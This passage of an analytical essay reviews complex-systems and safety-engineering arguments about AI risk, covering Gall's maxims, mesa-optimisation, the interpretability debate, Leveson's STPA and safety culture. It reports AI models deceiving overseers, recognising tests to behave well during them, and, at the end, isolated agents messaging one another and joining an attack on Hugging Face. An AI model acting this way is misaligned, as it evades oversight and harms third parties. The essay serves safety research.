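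Theorists had already argued that a capable agent would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Gall's version doesn't require an agent with a plan; a charity can come to put its own survival first without anyone there deciding that it should. But it is hard to extend this from charities to neural networks. A charity tries to survive because its staff depend on their salaries and because charities that neglect their funding close. A network's units have no such stake in its survival, and training keeps whatever reduces error, which need not favour survival. The theorists' argument explains better than Gall's maxim where a network's drive to survive would come from.

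"Intrasystem goals come first" concerns the division of work. A company splits its objective among its departments, but each department's goal is an imperfect copy of the company's, and a department that gains power can pull the company towards its own ends. Woodside and Hendrycks compared this to mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a network that itself pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. The usual illustration is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that systems theory had predicted this problem decades earlier in a more general form, and a reader on the EA Forum called this one of the essay's best insights.

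A company and a neural network can both end up pursuing goals other than the intended one, but this happens in different ways. Managers deliberately divide a company's goal among departments, and the departments' goals then drift. No one divides the goal when a network is trained. The network learns a goal that scores as well as the intended one on the training data but leads to different behavior in other situations. A company can audit the departments it knows it has, while a developer must first find out whether the network has learned such a goal.

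Gall also held that people ordinarily can't tell how a complex system will fail by looking at its structure, and have to find out through experience and testing. Woodside and Hendrycks concluded that inspecting a network's weights, or reasoning at a whiteboard, will miss some of the ways the network can go wrong. They especially criticized the plan to think very hard about a solution until it has no holes. They wrote that preventing failure in a complex system "is not a math problem", and that catastrophes can be avoided even though failures are inevitable.

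A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that engineers developed systems theory for dangerous machines, but never for one that could permanently disempower humanity, so they always had a second try. If people learn how a system fails only when it fails, they need the early failures to be small, and the essay offers no argument that they will be.

Woodside and Hendrycks drew the same lesson about tinkering from a companion maxim, that people discover a system's crucial variables by accident. They also used the engineer Tom Gilb's law that any system depending on human reliability is unreliable. They argued that advanced AI may move too fast for people to supervise, so preserving human values may require other AI systems as overseers. This is sensible about people but fits poorly with the rest of the list, because an AI overseer is also a complex system, and by Gall's reasoning nobody can predict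 from its structure how it will fail.

### Growing a safe system from a small one

Two of the maxims are about size, and at first they seem to conflict. The first is that a system made by enlarging a smaller one will not behave like the smaller one. Woodside and Hendrycks gave deception as an example. A weak AI system gains little from deceiving people because they will catch it, but for a more intelligent system, deception may be the better strategy. They therefore wrote that "scaling up an aligned system and expecting it to be fully aligned" was not an airtight idea. The second maxim is that every complex system that works grew out of a simple system that worked. From this they concluded that making today's simpler systems safe was a top priority.

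It is logically consistent to hold that a safe small system is necessary for a safe large one but not sufficient. Hendrycks gave that answer to a discussion question in his textbook. He wrote that scaling up a safe system does not guarantee a safe result, because new properties can "switch on" along the way, but that it is more likely to succeed than building a large, complex system from scratch.

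The practical difficulty remains, because "more likely than starting from scratch" may still be unlikely. Success depends on how much a developer can learn about the large system from the small one. If behaviour changes gradually, the developer can enlarge the system in steps, test it after each and stop when something looks wrong. That is presumably what Woodside and Hendrycks meant by scaling "carefully". It works badly in their own example, because a system that has become good at deception may pass the tests. The two maxims are therefore consistent, but they help least with deception, the failure that most worried Woodside and Hendrycks.

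The essay also leaves out that growing a working system from simpler ones requires people or nature to discard the many versions that don't work. Woodside and Hendrycks further inferred that if people cannot align a simple version of a system, they probably cannot align the complex version. This inference seems hasty, because larger language models follow instructions that smaller ones misunderstood, so at least some failures disappear as models get larger.

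### Prediction or redescription

Woodside and Hendrycks claimed that complex systems theory predicts things about AI as well as explaining them. But they matched Gall's maxims to power-seeking and mesa-optimisation after alignment researchers had worked out both, so neither match is a successful prediction, even though Gall's book is older than those ideas. Someone who read Gall in 1975 might have guessed that thinking machines would acquire unwanted goals, but could not have said which goals, in what kind of machine, or how anyone would detect them.

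The maxims are also hard to refute. Large systems do not always surprise the people who enlarge them. Khatri and colleagues, for example, predicted the second half of a very long training run from the first half. A defender of Gall could answer that Gall meant new kinds of behaviour, not the success rate on a fixed set of problems. That may be right, but the maxim gives no way to know in advance which behaviours will change, so it rules out very little.

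His claim about failures has held up better since 2022. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's weights gave a warning. Potts studies interpretability himself, so the admission goes against his interest. One case is weak support, but it counts for more because the claim was made before it happened.

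A fairer reading is that the maxims are useful for deciding where to look. They would be a poor basis for concluding that a line of research cannot work, though Hendrycks later used the idea that way.

### The defence of reductionism

The essay's "central lesson" is that reductionism, or explaining a whole by its parts, is not enough. One EA Forum commenter replied that this common claim is wrong because it rests on the assumption that reductionists must recombine the parts with linear equations, in which effects add up. The commenter argued that scientists who break up a nonlinear system can also use statistics, differential equations and iteration, which means computing the system's state repeatedly in small steps. The commenter's main example was the models that epidemiologists used to predict the course of Covid-19.

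The simplest model of this type shows what the commenter meant. In a population of N people, let S be the number who can still catch a disease and I the number who now have it. Then, each day,

new infections = β × I × S / N

recoveries = γ × I

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover per day. The infection term multiplies I by S, so their effects don't simply add up. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S / N is close to 1 and the outbreak grows only if β is larger than γ. If γ is 0.1, meaning an infection lasts about ten days, the disease dies out with β at 0.09 and spreads through the population with β at 0.11. This tipping point is a property of the population, not of any single patient, but it can be derived from facts about individual patients.

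Steinhardt later observed that during parts of the pandemic people relaxed when cases fell and took care when cases rose, which kept the average number of people each case infected close to 1. The simple model leaves out this behaviour because it holds β constant. A modeller can correct it by letting β fall as I rises. The corrected model is still reductionist, but someone had to notice the pattern in the whole population before modellers knew what to add.

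Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that interconnection makes analyzing a system part by part "less effective", which is true. They also made the stronger claim that such analysis "cannot give a good explanation of the whole", which is false for epidemics. The commenter conceded that iterative methods may give only statistical answers, but thought that only pure mathematics and logic offer certainty anyway.

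The commenter also complained that the essay did not follow its own advice, because it split a tangled subject into separate considerations and put them in bulleted lists. They had hoped for stability analysis of AI architectures, meaning calculations of whether a system settles again after a disturbance, but conceded that a list of heuristics was about the best anyone could do for managing a research community.

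Woodside and Hendrycks took the maxims of complex systems research and hardly any of its methods. According to a participant in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue on LessWrong, the field's founders defined it by a set of methods that researchers can apply across many subjects. *What complexity science and simulation have to offer*, an EA Forum post, recommends thinking "from the bottom up", by modelling the components as well as how they combine. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue thought that people who take a complex systems view of AI risk generally stated it less clearly than those who make the more classical arguments.

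### Steinhardt's version

In 2023 Steinhardt developed the idea in a post called *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* and credited Hendrycks as an early proponent. His definition stresses that the components adapt to their environment and to one another, so the system may counteract attempts to control it. For example, when a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, the new road can attract so many drivers that traffic ends up worse than before.

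Steinhardt argued that ordinary engineering would not be enough for such systems. Engineers like to build in modules so that a fault stays in one place. The United States government has separate branches for a similar reason, but over time the branches found ways to extend their power. Engineers also like redundancy, where several parts can do the same job. In a neural network, this makes control harder, because when a researcher changes one component, another may still do what the first one did.

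He then drew more specific advice from the analogy than the series had. Doctors avoid giving low doses of antibiotics because surviving bacteria can evolve resistance. By the same logic, he argued, developers should not start training a model with careless human evaluators and gradually bring in better ones. The model could learn to fool the careless ones and then improve its deception a little at a time. If the oversight were good from the beginning, successful deception would require a large jump from anything the model already did.

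He also took up Gall's maxim about growing complex systems from simple ones. If a model comes out of its initial training with unsafe goals, he wrote, developers should not expect later training to fix them. They might therefore teach a model to predict text and follow instructions before letting it use tools and act on the outside world. He also suggested training models to accept being shut down and to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. Some of this advice may be wrong, but unlike most of Gall's maxims, researchers can test it by training two models in different ways and comparing them.

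The sharpest critic in the comments rejected the post's central argument as partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and such a system will naturally be hard to control. The critic also objected that Steinhardt's examples stopped after one attempt. A government that fails to control something can see what happened and try again, and over repeated attempts feedback loops provide information as well as causing problems. The critic added that Steinhardt had not asked how much worse things would have gone without the branches of government, and that GPT-4 had readily complied when asked to write some of the post.

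The charge of circularity doesn't apply to Steinhardt's definition of complexity, which is based on interaction and adaptation rather than difficulty. But nearly all his examples were failures. A fair sample would have included the eradication of smallpox, where people controlled a pathogen spreading through human societies. The point about repeated attempts is the best one, and it agrees with Gall's view that people learn about failures from experience. The real disagreement is over whether developers will get enough attempts, and general facts about complex systems can't settle that.

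The joke about GPT-4 is a weaker objection, since Steinhardt had said that resistance to change was not yet common in deep networks. He expected it to arise later, though he admitted that single neurons are not adaptive agents as people, pathogens and companies are. He speculated that groups of neurons might come to behave like adaptive agents, by analogy with a compulsion in a human brain, which can produce reasons for its own continuation.

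Another commenter accepted the general picture and became more pessimistic because of it. Good oversight from the beginning helps only while the overseers understand what the model is doing, and this commenter thought no oversight would be good once the model was far more capable than its overseers.

### A wicked problem

Hendrycks gave complex systems a chapter in his 2024 textbook. In its *Conclusion* he called AI safety a "wicked problem", which requires continuing effort and strategies that can change, rather than a mathematical puzzle that somebody can solve once and for all. The book's discussion questions use plastic pollution as an example of a wicked problem, in contrast to a school timetable, a puzzle for which all the information is available at the start. Plastic pollution has many causes, and each remedy can have side effects. When one university campus banned single-use water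 bottles, people who had forgotten their own bottles bought more sugary drinks.

Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had refused him, so bachelors began paying women to say they had refused them. Hendrycks used this example to illustrate emergence, adaptation and self-organisation, since nobody coordinated the scheme. But it also supports the critics of the third essay, because an economist can explain the whole scheme by working out what each man and each woman stood to gain.

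### The argument against mechanistic interpretability

The idea that complex systems resist analysis by parts applied most directly to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to reconstruct a neural network's computation by identifying the units and connections that carry out a particular task. If the idea is right, this looks like the wrong way to study neural networks. Hendrycks wrote in 2025 that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because he doubted it would work.

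In 2023 he and a group of colleagues proposed an alternative, representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher gives a model many pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The researcher records the model's internal activity h for each prompt and subtracts one average from the other:

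v = average(h, honest) − average(h, dishonest)

The vector v is a direction in the space of the model's activity, and the researcher can use it without knowing what any particular neuron does. The researcher can estimate whether the model is being honest by measuring how far new activity points along v. They can also push the model towards honesty by replacing h with h + αv while it runs, where α sets the strength of the push.

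In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) turned this preference into a criticism of interpretability research. They compared its researchers to meteorologists who try to forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. They also noted that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argued, nobody would need so large a model. A summary that keeps the main patterns will also drop the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

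The argument about compression is strong against the hope of understanding a whole model at once, but weaker against narrow questions. A model is enormous, yet the answer to whether it has noticed that it is being tested may be short. The argument about rare cases also applies to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott favoured, because a single direction for honesty is a drastic summary of whatever the model is doing. The comparison with the weather is also unfair to its targets. Forecasters do not trace molecules, but they do analyse the atmosphere by parts at a well-chosen scale, dividing it into cells and calculating how each affects its neighbours.

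A reader had made much the same reply to *The limited upside of interpretability*, another post that argued from complexity. That post claims that the quickest way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its environment and watch. The reader answered that interpretability researchers mostly study features and the pathways between them, which are at a higher level than single neurons. If so, the two sides disagree more about how large the parts should be than about whether to look for parts.

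Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued from past research, whose returns they called "roughly nonexistent", and this half of their essay is harder to answer. In 2020 researchers showed that some saliency maps, which are pictures of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when they replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2021 others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to another kind when they tried different texts. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a single task, and their explanation got worse when they slightly changed the format of the questions. Saliency maps are a poor example because they do not describe a mechanism, but the other two examples are directly relevant to the criticism.

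The essay opened with the news that DeepMind had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature is a concept people can recognise. These features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The newsletter version made the broader claim that DeepMind was retreating from mechanistic interpretability itself.

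Three months later, without naming the essay, Potts answered the claim that complexity makes explanation impossible. He wrote that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed and deterministic. Biologists have not given up on explaining living things, and he thought AI researchers should be as ambitious. He was only partly right about design, because people design the training process, which then produces the weights. His comparison is still persuasive because a researcher can copy a network exactly, read every number in it, change one and run it again, which no biologist can do with an animal.

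This assumes that a network's reasoning consists of processes a person could grasp, an assumption Hendrycks and Hiscott rejected. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defended it as the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They required such explanations to be causal and falsifiable. This is a better basis for the dispute than general remarks about complexity, because researchers can test one proposed explanation at a time.

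In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the DeepMind team he led had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. Hendrycks, in a comment under the piece, thanked him for being open about the change and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

Nanda, however, reasoned from results rather than complexity theory. His team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features. The team learned little from better scores about what the method was good for. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that the method would give more reliable detectors in unfamiliar situations, which turned out to be mostly false. Nanda still would not rule out the ambitious version, given more time and money, and did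 not want everyone to stop working on it. He had also come to favour probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that they were "really simple, really boring" and that they worked.

Hendrycks deserves some credit for his early scepticism, but less for the theory behind it. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate among alignment researchers, came to a similar doubt after noting that the explanations so far accounted for little of the models' performance. That observation doesn't depend on any view about complex systems, and it would change if the explanations improved.

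Potts made a larger concession about safety, where he said he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability, because he was sure those tests would eventually stop working.

Anthropic soon ran into that problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity for this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The method supports what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, because it works on whole patterns of activity, as representation engineering does, and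 doesn't require a complete account of the network. But it came from the field whose returns they had called roughly nonexistent. The subtraction also removed only part of the problem, so the rate might not be 8% if the model had no idea it was being tested.

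## Safety engineering and safety culture

Woodside and Hendrycks borrowed the idea of looking for contributing factors, rather than a single root cause, from engineers and sociologists who study accidents. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* lists such factors and names Charles Perrow, Todd La Porte and Nancy Leveson as the main sources for the list. Those three disagree about whether serious accidents in complex systems are preventable, but the essay does not discuss their disagreement.

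### From root causes to failures of control

An investigator who uses the older method traces the chain of events back from the damage to what looks like the beginning, such as a cracked pipe or a skipped inspection. This is the root cause, and the usual remedy is to replace the part or retrain the person. The method assumes that an accident begins when something fails, so it suits machines whose parts break one at a time.

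NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 although every part had worked as specified. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the landing legs normally gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software was programmed to treat these signals as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines too early. The designers had not considered how the legs, the software and the engines would affect one another.

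Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model of accidents that covers such cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from the constraints that keep a dangerous process safe, such as keeping the power off whenever the access door is open. People, rules and machines enforce these constraints at several levels. A legislature directs a regulator, the regulator directs a company, and the company's managers direct the engineers and operators. Instructions go down and feedback comes up. Every person or machine that controls something in this hierarchy also needs an accurate picture of it, which Leveson calls a process model. The lander's software had an inaccurate one. After an accident, the investigator asks which constraint was violated and why none of the levels above enforced it.

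Control in this sense includes policies, habits and shared values as well as orders, so safety culture is part of the system engineers analyse.

Leveson also separates safety from reliability. A reliable component does what its specification requires, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other. Reactors of the Chernobyl design, for example, had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. This distinction is a problem for the first pillar of PAIS, which relies on benchmarks, because most benchmarks score a model by itself. By Leveson's reasoning, a good honesty score can't show that the system around the model is safe, just as testing one valve can't show that a nuclear plant is safe. The third pillar covers the organisation around the model, but the essay gives no method for combining facts about the organisation with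 the model's scores.

### The Bhopal disaster, analysed twice

In December 1984, water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The two react violently. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened, and poisonous gas spread over the city. At least 2,000 people died and about 200,000 were injured.

The older method traces the gas back to the water, and the water back to a person. A worker had been washing out pipes, nobody had inserted the metal disc that should have sealed them off, and water ran through leaking valves into the tank. The Indian government blamed poor maintenance, while Union Carbide said that an employee had sabotaged the tank. Both accounts trace the disaster to one person's act, and both suggest training or watching workers more carefully.

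An analyst using Leveson's approach begins with the constraints. Water had to stay out of the tank, the chemical had to stay cold, and any gas that escaped had to be neutralised or burned. The plant had equipment for all of this, but managers had switched off the refrigeration months earlier to save money. The scrubber, which neutralises gas, was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare tower, which burns it, for repairs. Feedback was also poor. Operators distrusted the gauges, and the siren sounded so often that people nearby could not tell when there was real danger. The plant was losing money, and the company had cut maintenance staff. A team from the parent company had reported serious safety problems in 1982.

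A thorough investigator using the older method could find most of these faults and add each one to the chain, but would probably miss their common source. The plant had moved towards danger over many years, until almost any change in routine could cause a disaster. Leveson and colleagues describe the same pattern in other accidents, and argue that if one event had not triggered the loss, another would have. The second analysis also holds whether or not there was sabotage, because the refrigeration was off either way.

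Some invented numbers show why a common source matters. Suppose each of three safeguards is out of action a tenth of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are out together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that the three devices fail only when a round of cost-cutting disables them all at once. Each is still out of action a tenth of the time, but the chance that all three are out together is now 0.1, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. An inspector who checked each device's record separately would see no difference.

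Leveson's method is itself vulnerable to hindsight. An investigator who looks for cost-cutting at a plant after a disaster will usually find it, but many plants cut costs without having a disaster. To learn how much a factor contributes, researchers also have to study plants that had no disaster.

### Whether anyone can prevent serious accidents

Perrow, a sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two features made a system dangerous: interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or follow, and tight coupling, in which a fault spreads before anyone has time to stop it. Perrow argued that in a system with both features, small faults will eventually combine into a large accident, and he called such accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable. In his view, backup devices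 do not solve the problem, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

La Porte, a political scientist, and his colleague Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers deal with deadly hazards every day but have few accidents. La Porte and Roberts called them high-reliability organisations and credited their record to technical expertise, stable procedures, a strong priority on safety, a willingness to learn, and redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

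Leveson and colleagues rejected both positions. They pointed out that Perrow had placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident and airliners rarely crashed. Mining, which he placed fairly low, has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they failed. Leveson and colleagues thought his basic mistake was to treat coupling as a property of an industry when engineers can choose it. The designers of air traffic control, for example, divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart so that controllers have time to correct their mistakes.

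Critics objected to La Porte's conclusions because he had studied organisations with unusual advantages. Their members knew almost everything technical about their work, and their technology changed slowly. Aircraft carriers, for example, had gone through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. In peacetime, a carrier's crew can delay flights in bad weather with few consequences, whereas most companies have to weigh safety against other goals. Because the researchers picked organisations with good records, they could not show that the habits they observed had produced those records. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, likewise argued that such findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

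Leveson answers that prevention depends on the particular design. Engineers can remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or loosen the coupling, and these measures usually cost less and work better than backups. This fits well with Woodside and Hendrycks's view that people can avoid catastrophes even though they cannot avoid failures.

AI developers also choose how tightly coupled their systems are when they decide how many other systems an agent can reach and how long it can act before a person checks its work. But customers pay for agents largely because of their reach and their ability to work unsupervised, so looser coupling would make the product less valuable. AI in general is also hard to place on Perrow's scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses his theory to explain how sensible local decisions can add up to danger, but cautions that anyone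 who applies it to a particular AI deployment must identify the interactions that matter there.

### The list of contributing factors

Woodside and Hendrycks listed fourteen factors:

- Pressure from outside: laws and regulations, the opinions of the public and of powerful people, and competitors with lower standards.
- Pressure from inside: demands to deliver quickly, and incentives such as rewards for speed or retaliation against whistleblowers.
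- Resources: the size of the safety team, its budget and share of computing power, and the cost of safety measures.
- Attention: alarm fatigue, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later ones, and cuts to inspection and maintenance.
- Design: a lack of redundancy, of overlapping defences, and of fail-safes, which let a system fail without doing much harm.
- Safety culture.

Most of these were present at Bhopal, so the list is a fair summary of what investigators find. Some also apply to AI in ways that are easy to check, such as whether a safety team has enough computing power to run its experiments. Woodside and Hendrycks recognised that alarm fatigue is a risk for the alignment community itself, because people who hear many warnings that never come true may stop caring about safety.

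A general list is a weak tool by Leveson's standards, though. She and her colleagues wanted analysts to model particular organisations, because a measure that helps in one, such as redundancy, can do harm in another. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, partly because managers trusted a second rubber seal, or O-ring, to hold if the first one failed. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail too, and the shuttle was destroyed. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, except against random failures in loosely coupled systems. Perrow thought it could even cause accidents. Woodside and Hendrycks listed a lack of redundancy as a hazard without saying when redundancy helps. A company that used two copies of one AI model to monitor an agent might get very little extra protection, since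 both copies would tend to miss the same things.

### Safety culture and the leading researchers

Woodside and Hendrycks singled out safety culture, and quoted Leveson's view that it is the most important factor to fix. They gave five marks of a good one:

- Preoccupation with failure, especially with rare failures and those nobody has seen yet.
- Reluctance to simplify, which means distrusting neat explanations of what went wrong.
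- Sensitivity to operations, or watching a system closely for unexpected behaviour.
- Commitment to resilience, or adapting quickly and trying new ideas when something surprising happens.
- Loosely specified structures, so that news can travel through the whole organisation without following a fixed chain of command.

Leveson and colleagues attribute nearly the same list to a 1999 work by Karl Weick and others from La Porte's school. Their version of the fifth mark is deference to experience. Woodside and Hendrycks therefore relied on Leveson for the importance of culture, but their description of a good culture came from research that she thought applied to few organisations. AI companies are among the least likely to qualify, because their technology changes every few months, nobody fully understands it, and safety is not their product.

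Leveson and colleagues also had doubts about letting front-line workers decide. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, which works because doing so there is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come too close to a plane taking off. Junior staff can safely make such decisions if one option is known to be harmless or if they can see the whole situation. Stopping an experiment on an AI model is usually safe, so a company could reasonably let many employees do it. Switching off a model that hospitals depend on can be dangerous, as breaking off a landing at a busy airport can be.

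The five marks may still be useful as advice about attitude. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on them to propose standards for alignment research, including a preoccupation with failure, but concedes that the original theory was about the structure and culture of organisations, not research methods.

Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes when someone mentioned alignment. In their view, researchers needed well-defined problems, funding, workshops and prizes before safety could become a norm. They favoured research on reliability partly because it gets people used to thinking about rare failures. They also advised advocates to contribute more than they complained, since top researchers tended to dismiss critics who had done little for the field. They thought public pressure might help, but only if it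 did not turn researchers against safety.

Woodside and Hendrycks cared especially about the most successful researchers. Experiments on the largest systems were becoming so expensive that very few people would be able to direct them, and most leading researchers were unsympathetic to safety. The field therefore needed to persuade more of them, including in China, and to help cautious people become leading researchers. Woodside and Hendrycks doubted that money would attract top researchers, since Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the three pioneers of deep learning, all still held academic posts although companies would have paid them more. Interesting problems seemed more likely to attract such people.

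Two of the three did change their minds. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning the public about AI. Bengio gave similar warnings, and later recommended the textbook in which Hendrycks called a robust safety culture at AI developers crucial. But neither controlled a company's largest training runs. Woodside and Hendrycks were probably right that a few people would have most of the control, but they looked for those people mainly among famous scientists. An executive who answers to investors may have more say over whether a training run goes ahead.

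### Competition

A commenter on the EA Forum asked who would enforce a safety culture when Google competes with Facebook and the United States with China. A company that spends more on safety has less to spend on capabilities, so a less careful rival may overtake it and build the dangerous system anyway. Woodside and Hendrycks had included competition in their list of factors but not explained how to reduce it.

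Much in the history of safety engineering supports the commenter. Leveson and colleagues found only one organisation that clearly put safety above everything else, a US Navy programme called SUBSAFE that keeps submarines from flooding. In 45 years the programme had not lost a submarine to hull failure. But the Navy has no competitors to put it out of business, and a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission, so safety and success seldom conflict. NASA was under more pressure. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the agency gave shuttle staff a screensaver counting down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station.

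Careful work may take less time and money than the objection assumes. Leveson's group simulated NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, using a model that covered everyone from Congress to the engineers. In the model, rushing development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work, and it made the design far less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from a simulation, however. NASA also has to find its mistakes before a launch, whereas an AI company can release a flawed model, earn money from it and repair it later, while other people bear much of the harm.

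If caution really is expensive, a regulator can require it of every company at once. Leveson's hierarchy places such a regulator above the companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals modelled on the US agencies that oversee nuclear power and aviation, on nuclear liability law, and on those industries' systems for reporting accidents and near misses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws on nuclear power, and argues that the rules should reward companies for dealing with new risks, not just for following set procedures.

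Such measures could address the commenter's first example, Google and Facebook, but not the second, the United States and China, because no regulator has authority over both countries. The two governments would have to make an agreement and find a way to check that both kept it. Shared professional attitudes could make such an agreement easier to reach, which is one reason to include Chinese researchers, but they are a poor substitute for it.

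### Applying STPA to advanced AI

The same commenter doubted that these methods would work on systems more intelligent than people. Engineers developed the methods for systems that people had designed for human use. In Leveson's hierarchy, the more capable party usually controls the less capable one, as when a government regulates a company. The commenter asked whether this implied that an advanced AI should be in charge of humanity.

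Since 2025 several researchers have tested how far the methods can go. Most use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which is Leveson's technique for finding hazards before an accident. It has four main steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards, or dangerous states of the system, could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
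3. For each control action, ask how it could become unsafe. The controller might fail to take it, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen, and design safeguards.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the steps to an imaginary AI company that uses an agent of uncertain loyalty in its own research. One of the control actions is for the safety team to shut the agent down. In the third step, Mylius considers the possibility that the team does this too late, and in the fourth, why that might happen. One possible explanation is that the company is in a race and wants to finish an important project, the safety team wrongly believes that extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to enforce a shutdown if the heads of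 research resist it. Leveson's method thus led Mylius to the commenter's objection about competition. The analysis leads to a specific remedy, giving the security staff that authority before an emergency, although it doesn't remove the competitive pressure.

Mylius thought the method found causes that a less systematic analysis might miss, but did not claim that only STPA could find them. The example was invented, so it does not show that any real company has this weakness. AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius recommended that the companies try STPA on a small scale. As evidence that this would take few resources, Mylius cited Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google itself estimated that finding them earlier would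 probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this was a test of ordinary software.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, discussed overseers who are less capable than what they oversee. They pointed out that engineers have already used STPA where a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people, who together know and can do far more than the executive, so the methods do not require the controller to be the more capable party. They acknowledged that the comparison has limits, because an AI system may be much faster than people and may be able to deceive them on a larger scale. An executive can also rely on courts, on employees who report one another, and on most staff wanting the company to survive, but people may have nothing similar with an advanced AI.

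Barrett and colleagues left open whether their approach would work for an AI system far more intelligent than people, and noted that no evidence on this could exist yet. They suggested that the analysis could be useful even if such a system were uncontrollable, because it might show the designers that they should not build it. Perrow had reached a similar conclusion about some technologies for different reasons. Showing this to designers would be valuable, but only if they were willing to stop.

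Other researchers have found technical difficulties that arise well before superhuman intelligence. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the steps of STPA match the parts of an engineered machine fairly directly, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) asks whether STAMP's techniques must change because developers specify so much of an AI system's behaviour through examples instead of written procedures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a sensible requirement that safeguards must always at least match the model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the organisation has to strengthen them or restrict the model. But developers can meet this requirement only if they know what the model can do, which is hard to find out if the model behaves differently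 during tests.

The method is easier to apply to the institutions around AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA and registers of algorithms to map who controls what. Such work supports the series' claim that engineers' methods can be useful for AI, but it has little to do with the extreme risks that concerned Woodside and Hendrycks.

### The Hugging Face incident

A real case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The following month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents'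 behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

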